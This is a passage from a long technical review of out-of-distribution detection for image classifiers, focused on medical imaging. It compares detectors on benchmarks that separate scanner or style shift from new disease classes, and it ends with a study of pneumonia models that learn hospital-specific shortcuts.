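| | SEM | 93.9 | 88.5 |
| ImageNet v near-OOD sets | MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 |
| | MOS | 72.9 | 66.2 |
| ImageNet v five near- and far-OOD sets | ASH | 89.7 | 76.3 |
| | RAS | 86.6 | 70.3 |
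| 200 ImageNet classes v the same five sets | RAS | 89.5 | 63.6 |

On the digits, energy-based detection drops from nearly perfect to far below chance because most house numbers get higher outlier scores than letters or shirts. MOS, which sorts the training classes into broader groups before classifying, had the smallest drop in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but it started from a lower score.

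A full-spectrum AUROC is a weighted average, so it depends on how many shifted images the designer adds. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues mix 45,000 ordinary test images with about 50,000 shifted ones (damaged photographs, renditions and the newly collected ImageNet-V2). MSP averages 60.8 over this mixture, which implies a score of about 47 when all the inliers are shifted images. That is slightly worse than guessing and consistent with its scores on shifted images in the ImageNet-OOD tests.

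SEM, the score that Yang, Zhou and Liu designed for this setting, tries to subtract the style. They assume that an image's features x consist of a semantic part x_s and a non-semantic part x_n that are independent of each other, so that p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). Then

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

SEM estimates p(x) with a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the network's final features. It estimates p(x_n) with another mixture, fitted to the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first convolutional layer. These statistics reflect an image's style more than its content. SEM therefore has the same form as the likelihood ratios used with generative models, but uses features instead of pixels.

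Subtracting the style density helps less than it appears to from the table. On the near-OOD digits test, the density of the final features alone had an AUROC of 87.3, and the subtraction added only 1.2 points. On far-OOD outliers, such as textures and scenes, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 60.8 to 69.7, but the style density alone reached 72.6.

Subtracting the style can also remove the information that separates inliers from outliers. Yang, Zhou and Liu built a COVID-19 benchmark with chest radiographs from a Valencian image bank as training data, and counted 375 COVID-positive radiographs from two other sources as inliers. SEM separated these inliers from CT scans and bone X-rays with an AUROC of 97.2, compared with 21.7 for MSP. But against CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, SEM scored 52.5, which is close to chance. The benchmark also contains no outlier like the sarcoidosis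 image, a chest radiograph showing a disease outside the label set.

Larger models have the same difficulty. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that every method it tested did best with ordinary ImageNet photographs as inliers and worst with damaged ones, where the AUROC was more than 20% lower. Some methods tuned on a few examples per class, such as CoOp and NegPrompt, also lost noticeably more performance on renditions than on newly collected photographs, and this gap was smaller for untuned methods. Even a little training can apparently make a detector depend on how its training images look.

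RAS, a 2026 method, has not closed the gap either. It sorts the numbers in a network's last feature layer and replaces each with the average value at that rank across the training images, so images then differ only in the order of the same set of values. RAS computes the energy score from the result. Its AUROC still falls by 16 points on ImageNet and 26 on the 200-class version, even though the replacement removes any overall change in the size of the features, which might be expected to cancel much of the effect of a new style. In the full-spectrum test on ImageNet, RAS scores about 51 on the hard group of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, close to guessing.

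### Known and new classes under the same shift

Full-spectrum tests compare shifted images of known classes with outliers that have not undergone the same shift. In use, a new scanner photographs both pneumonia and sarcoidosis. DART, the 2026 method in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, is designed for such streams and works in four steps:

1. It uses MSP to split the first batch into probably known and probably new images, and averages the features of each group.
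2. It scores each later image by its distance from the "known" average relative to its distance from the "new" one.
3. It splits each batch again using these scores and moves both averages towards the batch's own, so they follow the changing conditions.
4. It repeats this in several layers of the network and averages the scores, because blur and noise affect different layers.

On ImageNet, with 15 kinds of damage applied to both inliers and outliers, DART's AUROC averaged 89.1 over five outlier sets, compared with 80.0 for the next best method and 72.8 for MSP. KNN and ViM, which compare each image with statistics from the undamaged training images, scored 37.8 and 30.3, so a detector that relies on outdated statistics can do worse than one that uses none.

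The evidence is weaker for the cases that matter most in medicine. On ImageNet-O, which has some of the hardest outliers, DART led the next best method by only 66.6 to 65.8. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, another method had a higher AUROC than DART, 83.6 against 77.7. When all five outlier sets were mixed in one stream, DART's score fell to 68.1. In the main tests, half of every batch came from new classes, which gave DART a clear second group to find. The researchers report that it still works when only 1% of images are new, provided the averages start in the right place. A radiology department would see only a few patients with unlisted diseases, and their cases would probably be unlike each other. DART's scores also would not show staff that the scanner had changed, because the method adapts without signaling the change.

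The case for accepting shifted images depends on the classifier generalising to them. Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-50 labels 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly but only 54.4% of the full-spectrum mixture, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images alone. A detector with a perfect full-spectrum score would accept all the shifted images, and nearly two in three would get a wrong label without any warning.

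### Reporting the change separately

Other researchers want to detect covariate shift because classifiers often fail to generalise. According to Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, the 2020 detector Generalized ODIN counted every covariate-shifted image as an outlier. A single alarm for both kinds of shift is hard to act on, because the sarcoidosis image needs a radiologist, while a new scanner means checking the classifier's accuracy on that machine and perhaps retraining it. Jaziri and colleagues have worked on identifying the type of shift, which could allow separate reports.

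Reporting a change of source separately can take little extra computation, because SEM already computes a style density. On the ordinary digit benchmark, this density alone beat every complete detector, with an AUROC of 99.8. Yang, Zhou and Liu present that result as a criticism of the benchmark. It also shows that a few first-layer statistics can be enough to detect that images come from a new source, at least when the sources differ as much as handwriting and photographs do. If both scores are shown, the outside pneumonia case should appear as familiar content from a new source, and the sarcoidosis case as new content from a familiar source.

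Detecting a change in conditions gives little information about whether the change matters. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. There is no clear step at which a brightened image becomes an outlier. A sensitive detector might flag every image at the first step, although the classifier still labels four in five of them correctly.

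Medical image files normally record the scanner's make and model, so checking the file is a simpler way to recognise a new scanner than analysing the pixels. Pixel analysis is most useful for changes nobody has recorded, such as those caused by a software update or a part wearing out.

### Flagging only what the classifier gets wrong

Guérin and colleagues want detectors to flag images that the classifier misreads, whatever their source. Even an ideal out-of-distribution detector rejects unfamiliar images that the classifier reads correctly, which makes the system less useful, and accepts familiar images that the classifier misreads, which makes the system less safe.

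In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object that researchers usually present out-of-distribution detection as a way to prevent classifier failures, but then test whether a detector can tell datasets apart. They consider "what is an outlier?" a highly subjective question for covariate shift, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky also count Averly and Chao (2023) among the supporters of failure detection.

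Jaeger and colleagues compare methods using the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC). They rank a classifier's predictions by confidence, accept only those above a threshold, and record the share of accepted predictions that are wrong. The AURC is this error rate averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better; they multiply it by 1,000.

On Camelyon, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue, MSP's AURC was 10.1 for tissue from the training hospitals and 143 for tissue from other hospitals. This means the average error rate among accepted images rose from about 1% to 14%. On iWildCam, a collection of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, the AURC rose only from 62.3 to 69.5 at new camera sites, and with a vision transformer it fell from 86.1 to 70.6. New locations and equipment thus did great harm in one task and hardly any in the other, which strongly supports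 the view that a change of source is a poor stand-in for failure. But the AURC combines the classifier's accuracy with the quality of its ranking, so these figures do not show which of the two got worse.

None of the published methods beat MSP across the whole range of shifts. Detectors designed for outliers, such as Max-Logit and Mahalanobis, did best only when the new classes looked clearly different from the training data. Guérin and colleagues tested six monitors on 27 outlier sets with two networks, and likewise concluded that excellent out-of-distribution results can give a false impression of safety.

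Failure detection works only if the classifier's confidence still reflects its errors after the shift. Suppose the new scanner darkens inflamed tissue so that it looks healthy. The classifier may then label a pneumonia "healthy" with 99% confidence, and MSP won't flag the error. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why this can happen. MSP reduces all of a network's features to one number, and at any given image only one direction of change in those features affects that number to a first approximation. In a vision transformer with 768 features, an image's features can change in 767 other directions while the confidence hardly changes.

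The CANARY detector is designed to detect drift in the directions that MSP mostly misses. It removes the 512 main directions of variation from an image's features, measures the distance in the remaining directions to the 100th-nearest training image of the predicted class, and combines this distance with MSP. CANARY matched or improved on MSP in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shift. The gains were largest for natural changes such as renditions, and small where MSP already worked well. Two versions of the same network gained 0.42 and 0.08 AUROC points.

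Distance from the training images was useful here only as a supplement to MSP. Numerical precision matters too. Jaeger and colleagues found that the standard 32-bit format rounds many of a vision transformer's highest probabilities to exactly 1, which erases their order. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 94.9 to 85.9.

Judging images individually can also miss a gradual decline. If every scan from the new machine is slightly harder to read, each one might still fall short of the threshold for an outlier. Guérin and colleagues note that one could instead call a whole set of images out-of-distribution when accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. That definition suits monitoring over time, but they treat it as a different problem from judging single images.

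### Weighing errors against reviews

Jaeger and colleagues recommend that research on confidence scores start from a clearly defined use. An invented hospital shows why the use matters. It takes 1,000 scans a day, 300 of them on a new scanner, and its detector responds to the scanner. The detector flags 95% of the new scanner's images (285) and 5% of the rest (35), so a radiologist reviews 320 scans a day. In this example, the flags are unrelated to errors within each group, and the radiologist corrects every error in the reviewed scans. The classifier misreads 6% of the scans from the old machines.

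| | New scanner: 8% errors | New scanner: 30% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on new scanner | 24 | 90 |
| Errors on old scanners | 42 | 42 |
| Errors caught by review | 24.9 | 87.6 |
| Share of all errors caught | 38% | 66% |
| Reviews per error caught | 13 | 4 |

Reviewing 320 scans at random would catch 32% of the errors. With an 8% error rate on the new scanner, the detector catches only slightly more, even though it separates the two scanners almost perfectly. Its flag rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups.

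Suppose the hospital instead uses a mediocre failure detector, whose AUROC for separating errors from correct readings is only 0.70. Under the same assumption about the scores, sending its 320 most suspicious scans to review would catch about 59% of the errors in the first case and 57% in the second. The failure detector is therefore far better than the scanner detector in the first case, where the new scanner does little harm, and somewhat worse in the second, where it does a lot. It would fall further behind in the second case if the new scanner also made the classifier's confidence less reliable.

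Whether review is worthwhile depends on its cost. Let e be the error rate among the flagged scans, L the cost of an error that goes uncorrected and c the cost of one review. Review pays when

e × L > c

or, equivalently, when e is greater than c/L. If an uncorrected error costs as much as ten reviews, the break-even error rate is 10%. Flagging the new scanner then loses money at an error rate of 8%. The 320 reviews prevent errors worth only 249 reviews. At 30%, they prevent errors worth 876.

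If the hospital would do up to 20 reviews to prevent one error, the break-even rate falls to 5%, and even the old machines' scans are worth reviewing. The hospital should then review every scan, so it doesn't need a scanner detector. Detecting the scanner changes the right decision only when the break-even rate lies between the error rates on the old and new machines. The same rule applies to new classes, where the classifier is always wrong, so e is 100%.

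This approach gives up a common standard, because a detector that suits one hospital may not suit another with different costs. It also requires the error rate on the new scanner, which nobody knows on the day the machine arrives. A source detector, or the scanner's name in the image file, can pick out scans to check. In a sample of 100 scans, a true error rate of 8% would nearly always give an observed rate between 3% and 13%, and a true rate of 30% would give one between 21% and 39%. Checking that many, a third of one day's scans from the new machine, would therefore be enough to tell the two cases apart. But the sample would contain few patients with any one rare disease, so the classifier could fail on them while its overall error rate looks acceptable.

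## Medical image benchmarks and what detectors respond to in them

Like CIFAR-10 versus SVHN, most medical benchmarks change the content and the source of the images at once. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) assembles a broad set of medical tests, one part of which happens to separate the two changes.

### Three benchmarks, 14 datasets and 24 detectors

OpenMIBOOD applies OpenOOD's design to medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues trained one classifier for each of three tasks, used other datasets as outliers, and ran 24 post-hoc detectors on each classifier.

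| | Tissue slides (MIDOG) | Surgical video (PhaKIR) | Brain scans (OASIS-3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier's task** | Dividing cell, look-alike or neither | Which of six instruments is visible, if any | Normal cognition or Alzheimer's disease |
| **Covariate-shifted ID** | Same tumour type, other scanners | Smoke from cauterised tissue | Another type of MRI scan; a withheld MRI scanner |
| **Near-OOD** | Six other tumour types, from people or dogs | Other instruments, from three other datasets | Strokes; brain tumours; CT scans of the same group of patients |
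| **Far-OOD** | Cervical and breast cells with other stains | Bowel polyps; eye surgery | MRI of the heart and abdomen |

Full-spectrum tests don't require detectors to flag covariate-shifted images, but Gutbrod and colleagues do, because medical training data are often too scarce for a classifier to handle new conditions.

The best detectors on ImageNet did poorly on these images, and the reverse. The table gives average AUROCs for near-OOD outliers.

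| Detector | Three medical benchmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MDSEns | 96.1 | 54.5 |
| ViM | 80.7 | 72.1 |
| KNN | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| SCALE | 59.7 | 81.4 |
| MSP | 53.2 | 76.0 |
| Energy | 48.8 | 76.4 |

MDSEns computes the Mahalanobis distance at many layers of the network, including early ones, and takes a weighted sum of the distances. ViM and KNN use the last feature layer. SCALE, a variant of ASH, rescales the features before computing the energy score.

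Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors work well on medical images because these images vary less. The standard deviation of pixel intensity is about 0.15 in the tissue and surgical images, compared with 0.23 in ImageNet, and the classifiers have few classes. The detectors may also work well because the medical outliers mostly come from other machines, which can be partly tested with the tissue slides.

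### A new tumour, with and without a new scanner

MIDOG contains 503 microscope slides in ten groups called domains. The classifier was trained on domain 1a, which has one tumour type and one scanner. The other domains change the scanner, the tumour or both. Each row below gives the range of results across its domains, taken from the supplement to *OpenMIBOOD*. Residual is ViM's feature distance without the logits.

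| What changed from the training slides | MDSEns | Residual | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner only (1b, 1c) | 98.6–99.8 | 57.9–62.7 | 51.7–55.0 |
| Tumour and imaging conditions (2, 3, 4, 6a, 6b) | 99.0–99.7 | 63.6–72.6 | 51.8–58.9 |
| Tumour only (5, 7) | 71.5–73.8 | 54.9–64.5 | 53.7–60.2 |

Domain 6a differs from the training domain in tumour type, species, scanner and institution, and MDSEns separates the two with an AUROC of 98.95. Domain 5 also has a different tumour type, but it shares the training slides' species, scanner, institution and staining protocol, and the AUROC drops to 71.5. The result is nearly the same for Domain 7, which has another tumour type under the training conditions. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that much of MDSEns's success comes from covariate shift, which appears in early layers as changes in edges and colours.

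The gap is larger at a practical operating point. With a threshold that catches 95% of the images in domain 6a, MDSEns flags 2% of ordinary images from the training domain, but with one that catches 95% of domain 5, it flags 84% of those ordinary images. This difference is not visible in MDSEns's near-OOD average of 91.8 on the benchmark because five of the seven near-OOD domains change the imaging conditions as well as the tumour.

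MDSEns also had an advantage that a hospital could not count on. Its layer weights are set by logistic regression on validation data that include outliers, and in this benchmark those outliers came from the same near-OOD domains as the test outliers. Since most of those domains involve another scanner, the regression would tend to favour layers that respond to scanners. The other detectors used the validation data to choose one or two settings at most. Gutbrod and colleagues mark the MDSEns results as potentially misleading.

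Even so, MDSEns was the best of the 24 detectors on both domains where only the tumour changed. The next best scored 64.5 on domain 5 and 59.9 on domain 7. A different tumour type has a different tissue texture, so early layers may detect it without representing tumour type.

Gutbrod and colleagues call the change of tumour a semantic shift, but this is debatable. The classifier labels cells as dividing, look-alike or neither, and these labels still apply in another tumour. Every cell in domain 5 has a correct label, unlike sarcoidosis in the chest-radiograph example. The tissue test therefore compares a change of tissue with a change of scanner, and contains no new class in the strict sense.

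### Confident answers on unfamiliar instruments and smoke

MSP's average of 53.2 is close to chance, but it includes results far below 50, where the classifier is more confident about outliers than about inliers. One set of surgical outliers shows robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs. When the classifier predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on inlier frames and 94% on frames from the pig operations. The robotic instruments' features clustered near the grasper class, so the classifier apparently uses "grasper" for instruments that fit no other class. On these frames, MSP scored 34.6 and energy 14.4, while MDSEns scored 99.9.

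MDSEns had the opposite problem with smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues sorted frames into no smoke, medium smoke (visible), and heavy smoke (thick enough to obscure the instrument). MDSEns scored 84.4 on heavy smoke but only 45.7 on medium smoke. The researchers point out that medium smoke often lies away from the instrument, in regions that have little influence on the classifier, and they expect an organ classifier to respond to it more. They also write in the main text that Residual copes with medium smoke and ViM does not, but the results in their supplement are the reverse, with 63.6 for ViM and 39.1 for Residual.

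The clear and smoky frames in the smoke test also differ in more than smoke. All the clear test frames came from one operation that the classifier had not seen in training. The smoky test frames came from five operations, four of which had supplied clear frames for training, so they mostly show familiar patients and lighting. This may partly explain why MSP scored 23.8 on medium smoke, meaning the classifier was usually more confident about smoky frames than clear ones.

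The brain scans have a similar weakness. ViM separates scans made on the withheld MRI scanner from the training scans with an AUROC of 97.6, although both groups of patients have the same two diagnoses. It scores 98.2 on stroke patients, whose scans come from a different collection. Because ViM responds so strongly to a change of scanner, it could score 98.2 without responding to strokes.

### Is a CT scan of a known disease an outlier?

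The brain benchmark also includes a case that the usual definitions handle awkwardly. Hong and colleagues illustrate it with a classifier trained to distinguish two lung conditions on chest X-rays. Suppose it is given a low-contrast X-ray of one of these conditions and a chest CT slice of the same condition. Neither image shows a new class, so both count as covariate shift under the strict rule. But the classifier may well label the low-contrast X-ray correctly, whereas its output on the CT slice is meaningless.

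They therefore add a third type, contextual shift, for a change in imaging type or body part. A system should always reject such images. By contrast, they want training data to include varied views, protocols and patients, so that the model learns to cope with covariate shift.

Gutbrod and colleagues reply that this scheme does not account for certain semantic shifts, such as a change of species. They keep OpenOOD's categories but move an image into near-OOD if its context differs enough to make a wrong classification likely. CT scans of participants in the Alzheimer's study therefore count as near-OOD, because CT shows brain shrinkage less clearly than MRI. T2-weighted MRI, which renders tissue differently from the T1-weighted scans used in training, counts as covariate-shifted ID. Both sets keep the original diagnoses, so they are separated by whether the classifier is expected to fail.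 That is reasonable for a hospital, but it makes a benchmark's categories depend on a judgement about the classifier.

Hong and colleagues' distinction matches a difference in difficulty. In the studies they review, Mahalanobis detectors usually do well on contextual shift and poorly on new diseases. In *Know Your Space*, Narayanaswamy, Mubarka and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of shift on ten medical datasets. For new classes, they held out some of each dataset's classes, which keeps the type of imaging the same. For what they call modality shift, they used images of other organs or from other kinds of equipment. Their detector, trained partly on badly distorted copies of the training images, had an average AUROC of 98.5 for modality shift and 86.5 for new classes. New classes were harder on every dataset, and on a set of colon-tissue images the two scores were 98.9 and 71.2. If a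 benchmark averages both kinds of outlier, a detector's score mainly reflects how well it detects the easy ones.

### A histogram as a detector

If medical outliers differ mostly in pixel statistics, a method that uses nothing else should compete with deep networks. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested this on models that outline tumours or lung nodules in 3D scans. Their method, Intensity Histogram Features, has four steps:

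1. It resamples each scan to the same resolution, clips extreme intensities and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1.
2. It counts how many points in the scan fall into each intensity range, which gives a histogram.
3. It compresses the histogram to a shorter list of numbers.
4. It measures the distance to the nearest training scan's list, and a large distance marks an outlier.

A histogram doesn't record position, so shuffling every point in a scan would destroy the anatomy but leave the histogram unchanged. The method therefore cannot recognise an organ or the shape of a tumour.

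The table shows the share of outliers that each method accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of inliers, so lower is better. SVD measures distance in a compressed version of the segmentation network's features. MOOD-1 is a network trained to find artificial anomalies pasted into normal scans, and entropy measures the segmentation network's uncertainty.

| Outliers | Histogram | SVD | MOOD-1 | Entropy |
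|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, same tumour, other scanner | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| Brain MRI, other tumour, same scanner model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Chest CT, same task, other scanners | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Chest CT, COVID-19 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Average of seven MRI tests | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Average of six CT tests | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.78 |

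The histogram method had the best overall average, and an early version came second in a 2022 competition for medical outlier detection. Vasiliuk and colleagues conclude that some of their outliers are "trivial intensity changes", and recommend that benchmark designers use simple methods to look for such shortcuts. The linear white-noise test supports the same advice for CIFAR-10.

For the comparison in the second row, Vasiliuk and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of the disease by choosing scans from the same scanner model and with the same MRI settings as the training scans. The histogram method still separated the two sets perfectly. A large tumour may change a histogram a little, but perfect separation suggests that the two collections also differ in some other way, such as how each hospital processed its scans. Matching the scanner model therefore does not guarantee that two datasets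 have the same low-level statistics.

On chest CT, every method, including the histogram method, missed most of the scans from other scanners, probably because CT intensities follow a calibrated physical scale, while MRI intensities have no fixed unit. The change of scanner also harmed the model more on CT than on MRI. The overlap between the model's outline and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.50 to 0.18 on CT scans from other scanners, but only from 0.92 to 0.89 on MRI scans from another scanner, which the histogram method detected perfectly.

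Vasiliuk and colleagues also counted scans of healthy brains as outliers for the tumour model, and the histogram method flagged all of them. They question this set-up, since a segmentation model that finds no tumour in a healthy brain is right, and rejecting its answer should count as a mistake.

### Disease detectors that flag healthy scans

Some medical systems use outlier detection to diagnose disease. A generative model learns from healthy scans only, so it doesn't need labelled examples of every disease, and anything it reconstructs badly counts as a possible lesion. Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested this method on scans from a different source than the training scans.

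In one experiment, a VAE was trained on T2-weighted brain scans of 653 healthy people from a single study, then given slices with and without tumour from the BRATS scans, which come from different scanners and settings. Each group of BRATS slices was first compared with healthy slices from the training source.

| Slices compared with healthy slices from the training source | Reconstruction error | WAIC |
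|---|---|---|
| Other source, no tumour | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Other source, tumour | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Training source, artificial lesions | 0.87 | 0.81 |

WAIC combines the likelihoods from several models and penalises images on which they disagree. In the first row, neither set of images contains tumours but the sources differ, and the AUROC is 0.84. WAIC scores 0.87 on artificial lesions added to scans from the training source, so it detects a change of source about as well as it detects an artificial lesion. Tumour-free slices from tumour patients differ slightly from scans of healthy people, because a tumour can distort nearby tissue, but this is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

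Heer and colleagues then tested the medically relevant task of detecting slices that contain a lesion, with healthy slices from both sources as the inliers. Reconstruction error scored 0.72. Matching each scan's histogram to a training scan's raised this to 0.74, but tumour-free slices from the other source still looked abnormal, so correcting overall intensity is not enough to remove the difference between the sources.

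They also tried to tell the two causes apart by the pattern of errors. A lesion should concentrate the reconstruction error in one region, while a new scanner should spread it across the brain. Their entropy score for this spread reached only 0.65, below the result for plain reconstruction error. A radiologist alerted by such a system could not tell from the score whether the cause was a tumour or an unfamiliar scanner.

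### Tests that change only the imaging settings

More recent work defines outliers by how a scan was made. The most tightly controlled test is in *AdverX-Ray*, where Caetano, Viviers and colleagues (2025) X-rayed the same test object, a clock, on one Philips system and varied only the radiation dose, the exposure mode and the distance between the X-ray source and the detector. The training images used a normal dose at 110 cm.

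AdverX-Ray trains a VAE, which reconstructs and generates X-ray patches, against a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those patches from real ones. Reconstructions usually lack fine detail, while generated images tend to have too much of it, so the discriminator learns how much is normal for one machine. AdverX-Ray scores a new X-ray by averaging the discriminator's scores for 64 random patches. On the clock images, its AUROC was at least 99.5 for every change of settings. Because the object and the machine never changed, the detector must have responded to the settings. The other methods, apart from a typicality test, also detected the changes, and the likelihood from a Glow model had an average AUROC of 97.6.

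In a test closer to hospital use, Caetano and colleagues took chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from 29 machine models. They trained a separate detector on each of the five most common models and treated images from all the others as outliers. AdverX-Ray averaged 96.2, while Glow averaged only 52.7, with scores from 18.9 for one machine to 90.6 for another. The explanation is probably similar to the one for house numbers. Lowering the dose adds noise, which lowers an image's likelihood, while another manufacturer's images may be smoother, which would raise it. This result is harder to interpret than the clock experiment because the patients and perhaps the hospitals changed along with the machines. But all the patients had the same infection, so a new diagnosis cannot explain AdverX-Ray's high score.

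Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CURE-OOD*, kept the patient collection and the clinical task fixed. They used CT scans of 2,366 people with head and neck cancer, taken between 2005 and 2017, and trained models to predict survival and three kinds of relapse. They split the scans by one recorded setting at a time: pixel spacing, exposure time, slice thickness or X-ray tube current. For slice thickness, scans with 2 mm slices were the inliers and those with 2.5 mm slices were the outliers.

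The C-index, the chance that a model correctly ranks two patients by risk (0.5 is guessing), fell in all 16 combinations of outcome and setting. It fell only from 0.658 to 0.657 for survival when slice thickness changed, but from 0.891 to 0.593 for distant relapse when exposure time changed. The large drops are uncertain because each test set had 100 patients and only about 12% of all patients had a distant relapse. The two groups also contain different people, scanned partly at different times, so their treatment may have differed along with the settings.

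Standard detectors barely detected the changes. Averaged over the four settings, MSP scored between 0.50 and 0.55 depending on the outcome, and energy between 0.41 and 0.45. Zhao and colleagues explain that a survival model's outputs describe risk over time instead of confidence in a class, so a large output has a different meaning. Their alternative, HazardDev, adds up how far a patient's predicted risk lies above the training average in each time period, and scored 0.56 to 0.59. It therefore flags patients with a high predicted risk, including very ill patients scanned with ordinary settings.

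The settings may still leave traces in the images despite these low scores. All nine published detectors in the comparison use the model's outputs or its last features, and none measures the distance from the training images. Zhao and colleagues also resampled every scan to a common resolution, which may have removed part of the difference in pixel spacing and slice thickness.

They then compared how well detectors recognised each shift with how much the shift reduced accuracy. For HazardDev, the correlation across the 16 combinations was 0.26, and the rank correlation was 0.05. Some shifts were relatively easy to detect but reduced accuracy only a little, and others reduced it much more without being any easier to detect.

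### The same mark in different colours

How easily a low-level change can be detected may also depend on what the classifier has learned to look at. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks or colour charts, then used photographs containing these as outliers. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, than for black ink, which does not. They named the effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes overlooked someone in a gorilla suit.

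The photographs with red and black marks could differ in other ways, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the charts while preserving their texture. They turned red, orange and yellow charts black, and gave green, blue, black and grey charts the average colour of a lesion. All 30 post-hoc detectors scored higher on the lesion-coloured charts than on the blackened ones, so colour itself caused at least part of the gap.

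In another experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears as a bright area on a chest X-ray. The outliers were X-rays with an added square of varying brightness that covered 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis score detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.3 AUROC points on average. After the researchers darkened the heart in every training image and retrained the classifier, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, by 4.3 points. The squares were the same both times, so how easily they were detected depended on what the classifier had learned to look for. This supports Gutbrod and colleagues' suggestion that smoke would affect an organ classifier more than an instrument classifier.

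Across 40 detectors, the drop from similar to dissimilar colours on real ink and charts averaged 7.1 points for feature-based methods and 1.5 for confidence-based ones. On the recoloured charts, the average drop in the paper's results is 3.7 points for feature-based methods and 4.2 for confidence-based ones, which makes the difference between the two families less certain.

Anthony and colleagues attribute the effect in feature-based methods to how those methods scale distances. Colour varies a lot among ordinary skin photographs, so many of the directions in which the features vary most also encode colour. The Mahalanobis score gives these directions less weight, so even a large change of colour adds little to it. Missing such changes matters for patients because the classifier's accuracy was about 9 points lower on images with black ink and 20 points lower on images with purple ink.

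Varying the colours in the training images did not reliably solve the problem, and strong variation lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to the colour of the artefacts narrowed the gap for several feature-based methods. Anthony and colleagues found those directions using photographs with colour charts, and the correction also worked on ink marks. A hospital would still need examples of at least one kind of artefact, sorted by colour, to apply the correction.

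## Studies of AI across hospitals and scanners, and in use

A classifier can fail at a new hospital because the same disease looks different in images from the new machines, or because the classifier learned to use the hospital itself as a clue to the diagnosis and the clue no longer holds. Most comparisons between hospitals change both the machines and the reliability of the clue. The best-known comparison, from 2018, showed that the clue can be strong.

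### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American institutions: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from Indiana University's network. They trained networks on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, and tested them on new images. The table gives the AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC, with pneumonia images as the positive class instead of outliers.

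| Trained on | Same source as training | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital. It looks far better than them on the two hospitals' images combined because it ranked Mount Sinai's patients above the NIH's.

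That ranking works because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. In the pooled data, about 91% of the images with pneumonia therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. A score based only on the hospital has an AUC equal to the average of those two shares, about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a score and got 0.861.

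A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. It relied partly on the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but it did not need them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

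Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The two departments used portable machines from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so the machine was a clue to the diagnosis even within one hospital.

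To test whether networks use such clues, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the two training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
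| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. Unequal rates raised its AUC at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, whichever training hospital had the higher rate. The Indiana figures are imprecise because that collection contains only 39 pneumonia images.

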